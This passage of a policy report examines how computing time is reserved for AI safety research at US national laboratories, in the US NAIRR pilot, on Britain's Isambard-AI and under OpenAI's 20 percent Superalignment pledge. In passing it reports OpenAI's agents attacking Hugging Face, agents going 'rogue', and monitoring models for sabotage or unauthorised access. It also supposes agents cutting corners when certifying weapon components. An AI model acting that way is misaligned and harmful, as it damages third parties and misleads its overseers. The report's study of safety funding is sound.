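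But biodefense can use a lot of computing. By Hill's figures, one round of antibody design in the GUIDE programme takes about 3 million GPU-hours. A 5 percent reservation on Frontier would provide as many GPU-hours in a year as nine rounds use, although Frontier's GPUs may differ in speed from those in Hill's figures.

NNSA's next AI machines will go to Los Alamos. Mission will run only classified work and replace Crossroads, an older machine used for weapons work. HPE, which is building Mission, promises four times the performance of the previous system. Vision will be available for unclassified research and have AI capabilities similar to Mission's, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Nvidia, which supplies the processors, describes a third machine, Veritas, that will serve the laboratory's internally chosen research projects and test technology for the larger systems.

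HPE (2025) announced that the Energy Department is paying for Mission and Vision as part of a $370 million investment. NNSA (2025) linked the two machines to $115 million it received for AI under the 2025 budget law. The laboratory has cautioned that the project depends on future appropriations.

Vision could serve open researchers at Los Alamos much better than Tuolumne serves those at Livermore, if its AI capabilities match Mission's. It can also serve several groups of users at once, so a safety team wouldn't need the whole machine. But the laboratory describes Vision as building on the success of Venado, which also began as an open machine before moving to classified work. A safety team should try to get its hours on Vision guaranteed before an urgent classified project needs them.

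### Safety research on a classified network

Safety researchers could also move to the classified network with the machines. Los Alamos already lists "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats" among Venado's uses, alongside studies of how plutonium ages. The guardrails are probably measures to stop AI models from helping someone make a biological weapon, which would count as safety research. The laboratory doesn't say how many hours this work gets, so it could be a substantial programme or one small team. The listing shows that safety research can run on a classified machine, but not that it will keep its access.

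The best reason to work on classified machines is access to models. Companies are unlikely to put their closed models on Frontier, but OpenAI let Los Alamos install its o3 model on Venado. Users on an isolated network can't send questions to a company's servers, so the model must be on the machine itself. Cleared researchers can test it there using real nuclear or biological secrets.

How much more researchers can do depends on OpenAI's terms, which the public announcements don't describe. Evaluations only require asking the model questions and recording its answers, but interpretability requires access to its internal activity, and alignment training requires permission to change its parameters. If OpenAI allows only questions, Venado would be far less useful for safety research than Frontier running an open-weight model.

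Isolation also helps research on AI agents, because an agent that misbehaved couldn't reach the internet. Los Alamos has some experience with agents on Venado, where, according to Nvidia, a system called URSA helps scientists propose hypotheses, plan experiments, run simulations and analyse the results. Automated alignment research would need many of the same capabilities.

NNSA's budget is also growing. The Department of Energy requested $32.8 billion for it for 2027, an increase of $7.4 billion, or 29 percent. The whole department's budget would grow by $4.8 billion, so its other programmes would together lose about $2.6 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* notes that the House Armed Services Committee's defense bill would authorise $32.8 billion. This shows support for the request, but an authorisation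 doesn't provide the money.

Safety research might get little of this growth. According to NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, weapons activities would get about 95 percent of the increase. The budget for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which seems a better fit for testing whether AI models reveal nuclear secrets, would rise by 1 percent. Safety researchers would have steadier funding inside NNSA mainly if they could present their work as part of the weapons programme.

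Doing so would affect what they studied. NNSA would have good reason to pay for research on whether an AI agent makes mistakes when it tests a warhead component, but less reason to study whether a chatbot flatters or deceives its users.

A classified programme would also exclude many of the people who do safety research now. Getting a clearance can take many months, and foreign citizens generally can't get one. The laboratory would have to recruit from a small pool or train its own staff, who have clearances but may have little experience of alignment research.

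Secrecy would probably do more harm, because safety methods are most useful when every developer can adopt them. If a team on Venado found a way to make o3 less deceptive, it would need a security review before telling other companies, and outside researchers couldn't repeat the experiment on the same system. Chen and colleagues reported the side effects of their training, but outside researchers might not learn of similar ones in a classified result for years.

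NNSA would also be judging technology it wants to use. If safety researchers found that AI agents were cutting corners when certifying weapon components, the finding could delay a programme that the agency's leaders were promoting, and the public would be unlikely to hear about it.

But this is also a reason to include some safety researchers in the classified work, because nobody without a clearance could check those agents. Herbert Lin, a Stanford security scholar, told Scientific American that many people wrongly treat AI as an oracle. That mistake could be especially harmful in weapons work. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a legal scholar who used to work at Livermore, suggested using some of Genesis's resources for countermeasures and cybersecurity. His suggestion is fairly close to proposing a share of those resources for safety, though it concerns dangerous scientific results more than the behaviour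 of AI models.

AI safety tests for nuclear and biological dangers often need classified information, as does any check on AI agents that handle weapons designs, but research on deception, sycophancy and most jailbreaks doesn't. A sensible reservation of computing time for safety research would therefore put most of its hours on an open machine and a small part on a classified one.

Mission and Vision would suit this division because they will use the same Nvidia platform. A safety team could develop a method on Vision, publish it, and have cleared colleagues try it on Mission. Nvidia describes Vision as a place for scientists to test methods before moving into "higher-consequence work". The agreement would need to count open and classified hours separately, because otherwise NNSA could meet its whole promise with classified hours, which most safety researchers can't use.

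## Public computing offered to safety research in the United States and Britain

Even when a machine stays open to outside researchers, safety research isn't guaranteed time on it. The United States and Britain have each singled out safety research in a new public computing programme, but neither committed a specific number of hours to it. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) made safety the theme of its first call for projects. Britain promised a government safety institute priority on its new AI supercomputers.

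### The first American call

The National Science Foundation launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024 because President Biden's executive order on AI required it. The pilot offers researchers computing pooled from federal agencies, universities and companies. MeriTalk's *NSF DoE Award 35 Projects First Round Access to NAIRR Pilot* reports that the foundation and the Department of Energy first invited projects "focused on advancing safe, secure, and trustworthy AI".

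On May 6, 2024, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects selected for the National AI Research Resource pilot. Twenty-seven received time on machines funded by the foundation and eight on Department of Energy systems, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. The department contributed resources including Summit at Oak Ridge and the AI Testbed at Argonne, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF, DOE Announce Selection of 35 National AI Research Resource Pilot Projects*.

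Neither was a flagship. Frontier had already overtaken Summit, which Oak Ridge shut down that November. The call that favoured safety offered the Department of Energy's older and more experimental machines. Researchers who wanted its best ones, Frontier and Aurora, could compete for time through INCITE, according to the department's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), but INCITE gives safety no preference.

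The pilot also supported each project for only six months, according to Tim Sandle in Digital Journal. A team that spent two months adapting its code would have had four left for research.

The winning projects covered much more than AI safety. FedScoop cited projects on language model safety, synthetic data for protecting privacy, a model for aquatic sciences, and AI for identifying agricultural pests. Vivek Srikumar, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, received computing time for research on making AI systems more trustworthy. Argonne's three projects were about AI substitutes for large simulations, tools for climate research, and trustworthy AI in science.

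Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* describes NAIRR's ultimate goal as infrastructure that will help advance "safe, secure and trustworthy AI for science". The words "for science" matter because a model that reliably predicts rainfall would fit that description, even though building it may teach nobody anything about deception or misuse.

The reviewers may have applied the theme correctly. "Trustworthy" can mean accurate, private, fair or hard to hack, and most applicants could claim at least one of these qualities for their project.

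### From safety to general access

Safety was the subject of the call, but it soon became at most one subject among many. On the day of the first awards, the pilot began taking applications from researchers and educators. By October 2024, it included 12 federal agencies besides the National Science Foundation and more than 25 contributors from outside government. In *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, Bates described its purpose largely as reaching talented people throughout the country.

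Six projects at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were among those that won computing time through NAIRR and INCITE. They received it to train and test foundation models for science, large models that scientists can adapt to many tasks (Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI Initiative projects receive NAIRR, INCITE awards for foundation models*). The projects mainly aim to make AI more useful to scientists.

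In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, the source of the pilot's safety language. The Department of Energy has since put its effort into the Genesis Mission.

Nobody appears to have published what share of the pilot's later awards concerns safety. An outsider could count them using the project descriptions on the pilot's website, but the result would depend heavily on how safety is defined. Of FedScoop's four examples, one would count under a strict definition and two under a generous one, although the pilot evidently accepted all four.

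The hours awarded to the first 35 projects don't appear to be public either. CSET's estimate for the whole pilot equals roughly 3 million H100-hours if the chips run at 30 percent of peak speed. A fixed 5 percent share would have been only 150,000 H100-hours, enough for about nine of the week-long alignment experiments with 12 AI agents.

A fixed share of computing hours would have been harder to drop than the pilot's safety priority, which the organisers could remove just by writing the next call differently. If they had promised 5 percent of the hours, they would have had to keep supplying them or openly reduce the figure. But with a definition as loose as "trustworthy AI", they could have met that target with pest identification projects.

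### Britain's promise of priority

Britain promised computing to a specific institution rather than for a research topic. On November 1, 2023, as the government opened an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it tripled its investment in a new AI Research Resource (AIRR) to £300 million. The money would pay for Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer at the University of Bristol, and connect it to Dawn, a smaller one at Cambridge. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran British AI policy at the time, said in *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* that the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team studying the most advanced models, would get "priority access" to both.

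The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) repeated the promise of priority access but didn't define it or specify any number of computing hours. Priority access could mean that the institute's jobs go to the front of the queue, which would let it start a large experiment within hours or days. It could also mean that officials read the institute's applications first, in which case it might still wait weeks for other people's projects to finish.

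DSIT said the institute would receive the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed that much.

The terms of the grant that pays for Isambard-AI commit the university to supporting "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", alongside research by universities, nonprofit organisations and public bodies (Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard AI Project Description*). The grant runs until December 2029, with an option for another year. A commitment in a grant should be harder to drop than one in a press release, but this one doesn't require any particular amount of safety research, so a few projects a year might satisfy it.

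The institute once looked likely to get power over other users as well. A PoliticsHome article from the year after the summit said that the institute would help approve projects and be able to examine code running on Isambard-AI, though nobody had worked out the details. The published rules for the main 2026 call leave the final decision to two other bodies and mention no role for the institute.

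The institute also had to wait for the machine. Research under the grant was expected to begin in December 2024, but Isambard-AI formally launched in July 2025, about 20 months after the promise. Some researchers had early access to parts of the AIRR in the six months before that. The institute presumably rented computing or used other government machines in the meantime. Safety researchers who accept a share of an unfinished American machine such as Solstice will probably need some money to cover a similar gap.

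### How Isambard-AI is divided

Isambard-AI has 5,444 GPUs, each roughly equivalent to an H100, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025). Running continuously, they would supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year. The call, which opened just before the machine's formal launch, named four priority areas: fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security. It did not list safety, although an alignment project might have qualified as fundamental research.

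Later calls followed the government's AI for Science strategy. The first offered each project 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours, according to the UK government's *AIRR compute opportunity AI for science*. A separate route for innovators had 2 million GPU-hours in total across Isambard-AI and Dawn, according to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most public research money in Britain and helps manage time on the AIRR.

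The table shows the main ways to get access to Isambard-AI in 2026. The first three come from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, and the total for open access comes from the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026).

| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers from universities, companies and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 per project |
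| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 per project |
| AI Open Access | Projects in the AI for Science priority areas | 50,000 to 1.4 million per project, 8 million in total |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups that the government backs | No published total found |
| AI Security Institute | The government's own safety researchers | No published total found |

The open access call, which closed in July 2026, offered 8 million GPU-hours, about 17 percent of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. That was more than twice CSET's estimate for the entire NAIRR pilot, if that estimate assumes similar efficiency. The call's six priority areas were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medical research and quantum technology.

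A university team studying deception would have had to apply under AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms and software tools. The team would have started at a disadvantage because assessors scored applications partly on how well they fitted the priority areas. Applicants reviewed each other's proposals, and the organisers chose partly at random among those that scored well enough.

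The Gateway route appears to be open to any subject. Its limit is too low for one of the week-long agent experiments but would be enough for many evaluations and for interpretability work on medium-sized models.

Start-ups have been the most visible source of demand. In June 2026 the Sovereign AI programme, which supports British AI companies, announced that it would double the AIRR computing available to them. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU-hours. That is about 1.4 times what all of Isambard-AI could supply in a year. Some start-ups probably asked for more than they needed, but the requests gave ministers an obvious reason to increase the programme's share.

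Researchers have also used the machine heavily. Alam (2026), in *AIRRPORT*, counted about 900 projects and 2,000 users on the AIRR's application portal since July 2025. A minister put the number at more than 350 projects as of January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The counts may differ because a project on the portal needn't have started running.

No public figure appears to exist for the hours that the institute has used, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses a tenth of the machine or almost none of it. The government could publish the institute's hours every quarter, because the portal lets officials who award time track how projects use that time and produces usage reports on demand.

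### What the new name changed

On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said its work "won't change", but DSIT's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

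The original 2023 remit had four areas of evaluation. Three of them (dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and loss of human control) fit easily under the new name. The fourth was AI's effect on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, psychological harm and effects on democracy. The renaming therefore removed part of the fourth area and added more work on crime. Kyle's statement is roughly right for researchers who study deception or biological weapons, but wrong for those who study discrimination.

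The institute's budget didn't fall. It received £240 million from the government in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's column *AI oversight*. In May 2026 the New York Times put its total backing at £360 million and its staff at about 100, in an article The Indian Express ran as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The two totals probably overlap. The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by March 2026, according to DSIT's annual report (2026).

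The British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute on October 24, 2026, two days after governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The money would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60 percent if the government spread it over three years.

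The wording of the computing promise also became stronger. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) set out ten actions, the fifth of which was to "guarantee dedicated compute access" for the institute and the Sovereign AI Unit. Dedicated access sounds better than priority access because it suggests capacity that other users can't take. But the ten actions don't specify how much compute is guaranteed, and they make the same promise to the Sovereign AI Unit, whose purpose is to build up the British AI industry.

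### Computing for outside researchers

The AI Security Institute's access to Isambard-AI does little for safety researchers who don't work there. The institute's main offer to them is the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The institute later reported that new partners had brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and announced the first 60 grantees. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*.

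Grantees get their computing from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. At the launch, Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) put AWS's contribution at £5 million in cloud credits. At $2.50 per H100-hour, that would buy about 2.7 million H100-hours, slightly more than 5 percent of Isambard-AI's capacity for a year. Sixty grantees could have about 44,000 hours each, enough for two or three agent experiments lasting a week each. Amazon may well charge more than $2.50, and the credits would then buy fewer hours.

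There are practical reasons for a British safety fund to rely on an American company's computers, even though UKRI is both a partner in the fund and a manager of Isambard-AI. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a global fund, while the open access call on Isambard-AI accepts only researchers based in Britain. A cloud account also lets a small team start quickly and keep an AI agent running for days without waiting in a queue.

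The computing appears to come mainly from Amazon, which could decide not to renew its gift. The grant money comes from many sources, so losing one contributor would hurt the fund but wouldn't end it. A national laboratory could provide a backup by promising computing hours to the same sort of researchers, especially those who want to publish work on open-weight models.

### Whether security protected safety research

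The main evidence that the new name protected safety research is that, within six months of the renaming, the institute had a guarantee of dedicated computing and had launched a fund for alignment, the part of safety research that sounds least like policing or defence. The fund's organisers ask for ways to reduce "safety and security risks from misaligned systems", so they evidently consider a system pursuing the wrong goals a security problem.

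Ministers seem to agree. In a June 2026 debate on AI and national security, a minister said the institute was "looking closely at the question of alignment" and that the government supported this work in particular (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). Security incidents have also helped to justify larger budgets, because it is easier to ask a finance ministry for £120 million when websites are going offline.

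The timing doesn't prove that the British institute's new name secured its funding. In 2023, when the institute still had "safety" in its name, the government promised it funding for the rest of the decade. The American testing center also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, but its budget is still far smaller, so a new name wasn't enough to secure similar funding. The British institute's early start, technical staff and agreements with AI companies probably mattered more.

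British officials had another argument for alignment research besides security. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it argued that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust. This argument appeals to ministers who want economic growth, and it could help safety research survive even if security became less fashionable.

There is also good evidence that the security label narrowed the work. The government explicitly dropped bias as a focus and added a team for criminal misuse. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts more than £415 million in new money for AI security in the 2026 Budget, of which the institute gets £120 million, or 29 percent. The rest pays for biosecurity, cyber defense and a center that looks for software vulnerabilities.

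The biosecurity programme will also receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. That could be 40 times the cloud credits that Amazon offered alignment researchers when their fund launched. However, the companies set the value of their own contributions, and model credits can't be used for training. The Budget also includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue (Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026)). Its investigations could be very useful to safety researchers, but the unit is meant more to respond to failures than to prevent them.

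Access to models has proved as important as access to computers. The institute became known for testing closed models. These tests mostly don't need Isambard-AI, because they involve sending many automated questions to a company's own system. In April 2026 the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

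By September the institute's access to new models was less secure. It said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October a British minister said the institute was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Treating AI as a security matter may therefore bring in domestic funding but make foreign governments more reluctant to share their models.

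The security framing seems to have helped the institute much more than other safety researchers. The institute's work on loss of control and alignment survived under the new name and probably grew. But university researchers seeking time on Isambard-AI have seen calls that favour science and, in one case, defence. The same could easily happen in the United States, where NNSA has a much stronger claim to security money than any university alignment group.

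### Priority access compared with a fixed share

Priority access suits urgent work better than a fixed share. Suppose a company releases an open-weight model and the institute wants to find out how easily someone could retrain it to help make weapons, using 1,000 GPUs for a week, or 168,000 GPU-hours. The institute could finish in little more than a week if it went to the front of the queue, but the same work would take almost 26 days on a strict 5 percent share of Isambard-AI, or 272 GPUs. By then, many people would have downloaded the model.

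A fixed share is better than priority for long research programmes, because priority doesn't determine who goes first when several users have it. The open access rules allow officials to pause a project to make way for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". The institute's work could qualify, but so could a defence project or, conceivably, one from a promising start-up. The institute and the Sovereign AI Unit are both guaranteed dedicated computing, and the ten-point plan has no rule for choosing between them if the machine is full.

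The difference between promising a number of hours and promising a percentage grows as the computers do. The government plans to increase the AIRR's capacity twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 AI exaflops. Five percent of Isambard-AI is about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year. If the institute were promised that fixed number of hours, its share of the whole resource would fall to around a quarter of 1 percent by 2030. If it were promised 5 percent of the AIRR instead, its computing would grow along with everyone else's. Without either figure, the government could claim to have kept its word whether the institute's computing grew or stayed the same.

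The British promise has at least survived considerable political change. A Conservative government made it in 2023, and a Labour government renewed it in 2025. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Science policy went to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which now makes the final decisions on open access awards with UKRI.

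This last change could weaken the institute's position. One department used to be responsible for both the institute and the computers, so its minister could settle disputes over access. Now the institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, while BIST, which has a mission to promote business and innovation, helps to allocate the computers. The Cabinet Office is close to the prime minister, which may give the institute enough influence to get the computing time it needs, but a written commitment to a specific number of hours would strengthen its position.

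In June 2026 the prime minister announced £750 million for another AIRR supercomputer, which will combine established processors with newer designs, and the government has been looking for a site to host it (DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*). The grant for Isambard-AI listed safety as a purpose but did not reserve a share of the machine for it. The grant for the new machine could reserve a percentage for safety, specify how much of that is for researchers outside the institute, and let the institute borrow additional GPUs in an emergency.

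## OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, pledged a fifth of its computing power to safety research. Neither the American nor the British government had promised such research a specific amount. Less than a year later OpenAI closed the team that expected to use the computing, and people familiar with the team said it had never received close to the promised amount.

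### The wording

OpenAI made the pledge on July 5, 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team and aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. In an early plan for automated alignment research, they intended to build an AI system roughly as good at this research as a person, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work.

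OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) words the pledge in two ways. In the opening paragraph, the company announces the new team and says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment and says it expects many teams to contribute. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

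The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. That amount is unclear, since "secured" could mean only the chips already running or also include chips on order.

The timing was just as vague. According to one person Kahn interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the computing in the fourth.

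### A fixed amount in a growing company

An example with invented numbers shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing in the first year after the pledge and doubled its capacity every year. Over four years it would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. Safety research would get 300 units if it received a fifth of each year's computing, 80 if it received a fifth of the 2023 level every year, and 20 if it received a single fifth of the 2023 level spread over the four years.

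The table shows safety's share of all the computing over the four years under three illustrative growth rates.

| Assumed growth | A fifth of each year's computing | A fifth of the 2023 level every year | A fifth of the 2023 level, spread over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Doubles every year | 20% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Triples every year | 20% | 2% | 0.5% |

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier. OpenAI's computing was therefore growing faster than the world's total.

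A fixed amount has some advantages. A company can promise computing it already has without worrying that growth will stall, and researchers know how much they can plan on. But the models that safety researchers need to study keep growing. If an experiment on a new model takes ten times as much computing as on the old one, the same amount is enough for only a tenth as many experiments.

Some researchers have proposed setting aside a share of a company's computing, so that the amount would grow with the company. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants minimum shares of AI companies' computing for customers and for transparent safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the constant shares Gan tested, committing to one before anyone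 knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also makes models more capable.

When safety's extra computing comes from customers, the model's baseline plan provides it early, because safety knowledge reduces later risks. OpenAI's wording allowed most of the pledged computing to arrive in the fourth year. In the model, early safety computing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, but the 75 percent is an assumption, so the result is a better guide to timing than to the size of the benefit.

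A national laboratory's machine hardly changes in size until the laboratory replaces it, so reserving a percentage of its computing power is nearly the same as reserving a fixed amount. When a faster machine replaces it, the same percentage provides more computing power.

### Refused requests

The Superalignment team got its computing through OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra "flex" computing. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that its budget never came close to a fifth of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that senior managers routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the rejections, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

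The team still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to his requests for comment. The main claim is still fairly credible, since all the sources agreed on it and Leike said something similar under his own name. After resigning in May 2024, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He didn't say what share the team had received.

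The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever then stopped working at OpenAI, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for computing. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean that even the support of Sutskever, a co-founder, hadn't been enough.

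OpenAI's managers may have had ordinary reasons for refusing chips to researchers working on controlling superintelligence. Other groups wanted the same chips, and a manager who compares requests one at a time will usually find one likely to bring a quicker return. Reserving a share of the chips is supposed to prevent that comparison, but OpenAI apparently never changed its budget process to match the reservation it announced.

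Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) relayed a report that their work would become part of broader research efforts. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that by August the company had lost nearly half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

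### How OpenAI described the promise afterwards

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike in May. They thanked him and said the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work, with an emphasis on rigorous testing. According to Kahn, they preferred testing models under development to theoretical work on controlling future ones. That would be a reasonable research strategy, but the company had not promised the computing for it.

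In a July 2024 letter, five senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" and, if not, what the actual percentage was (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). Their question left out the pledge's words "secured to date", so it described a much larger promise than the one OpenAI had made.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in reply that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent of its computing for safety-related research "over multiple years". Altman then posted that the company had committed "at least 20%" of its computing to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

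OpenAI could defend this description by noting that it had always expected many teams to contribute. But the original promise was for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. Counting all safety work would make the promise much easier to keep.

OpenAI may have kept its promise on the loosest reading. In the example where computing doubles every year, a fifth of the 2023 level is only 2.5 percent of the fourth year's total, and a large company could easily use that much for safety testing and monitoring. The four years also don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI can still say it has time. The Superalignment team could therefore have gone without the computing it expected while the company technically kept its promise.

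### What the companies disclose now

OpenAI published a separate 20 percent figure in August 2026, which measures the computing used to monitor its models rather than the computing it pledged. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that checks AI models during training and testing for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. The company estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the inference computing (computing used to run models rather than train them) that it covers. OpenAI did not reveal what share of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

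Monitoring is useful safety work, but it is mostly ongoing overhead from developing dangerous models. If the monitored inference made up an eighth of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would use about 2.5 percent of the total. That would equal a fifth of the 2023 level in the example above, even if OpenAI ran no alignment experiments.

OpenAI did give safety some priority that summer. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it restricted what its most capable models could do in training and moved the research to more secure systems, giving safety and alignment work priority in the move. OpenAI also says that most of the computing for its Astra training experiments between July 20 and August 6 went to testing safety and security improvements.

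But restricting one kind of work doesn't necessarily free computing for safety. On August 7 OpenAI imposed further restrictions on Astra. Over the following week, the processors allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 percent and those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The increase offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that models of Astra's class had been using about a quarter of the processors in the analysis, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent. Researchers evidently found other uses for the chips within days. Anyone who wants safety research to get the computing freed by such a slowdown would need to claim it in advance.

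OpenAI doesn't disclose in its 2026 posts how much of its computing goes to alignment research. The company now aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and notes that such a system could also do alignment research. In 2023, it had promised computing to build an automated researcher specifically for alignment. The system it now plans could still be very useful for safety, but someone would have to decide how much of the system's time to spend on safety research.

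Staffing is also hard to track from outside. The Next Web, citing Axios, reported that several senior alignment staff and the head of ethics had left OpenAI, but departures alone don't show how many people remain or whom the company has hired.

Anthropic has given a more direct figure, estimating that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development computing from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development driven by AI systems used about 12 percent. The two categories may overlap, since an AI agent can run safety experiments.

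Anthropic's figure is an actual percentage of a stated total, which is more than OpenAI has provided. But it covers only one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. The total includes only computing used for research and development. If that was half of the company's computing (an assumption), safety's share of all its computing would be about 3 percent.

Comparing how much computing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind devote to safety would require figures that count the same work over the same period. OpenAI says companies should have to report publicly on their progress in automating AI research, which it says it now does voluntarily. A similar rule for safety computing would need a common definition and someone with access to the companies' internal records to check the figures. The independent auditors in the White House accord could perhaps do this.

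### What would be similar at a national laboratory

A laboratory could easily make a promise as vague as OpenAI's. If the Department of Energy promised safety researchers 5 percent of "Genesis computing", that could mean 5 percent of the department's half of Lux, of all the laboratories' machines, or of a total that also included commercial clouds. Officials could choose the smallest total after the announcement, and safety researchers would have little basis to object.

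At OpenAI, the executives who decided on the safety team's requests were also responsible for the research and products competing with it. Darío Gil, who oversees both the Office of Science and Genesis, would also be in a similar position. Safety research could be denied computing time even if he didn't oppose it, because he could judge a fusion or materials project more urgent each time someone asked.

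The national laboratories already publish more about how they allocate computing time than OpenAI does. Outsiders could use INCITE's list of awards to add up the hours promised to safety research, though not the hours used. They would find it harder to count discretionary time and time on classified machines.

Commercial pressure is much weaker at a national laboratory. OpenAI could use a chip to serve paying customers or develop its next product, so giving it to a safety team cost the company potential revenue. Oak Ridge doesn't charge for open research on Frontier, so it wouldn't lose income by giving some of the machine's time to safety instead of chemistry. AMD's half of Lux is a partial exception.

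The biggest difference between OpenAI and a public laboratory is that the laboratory answers to a legislature. The five senators could ask OpenAI about its promise, but the company chose how to answer and didn't have to open its records. Congress controls the Department of Energy's money, so it could pass a law requiring the department to reserve a share of computing time for safety and publish the hours used.

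## Set-asides fixed by law: genome ethics and small business

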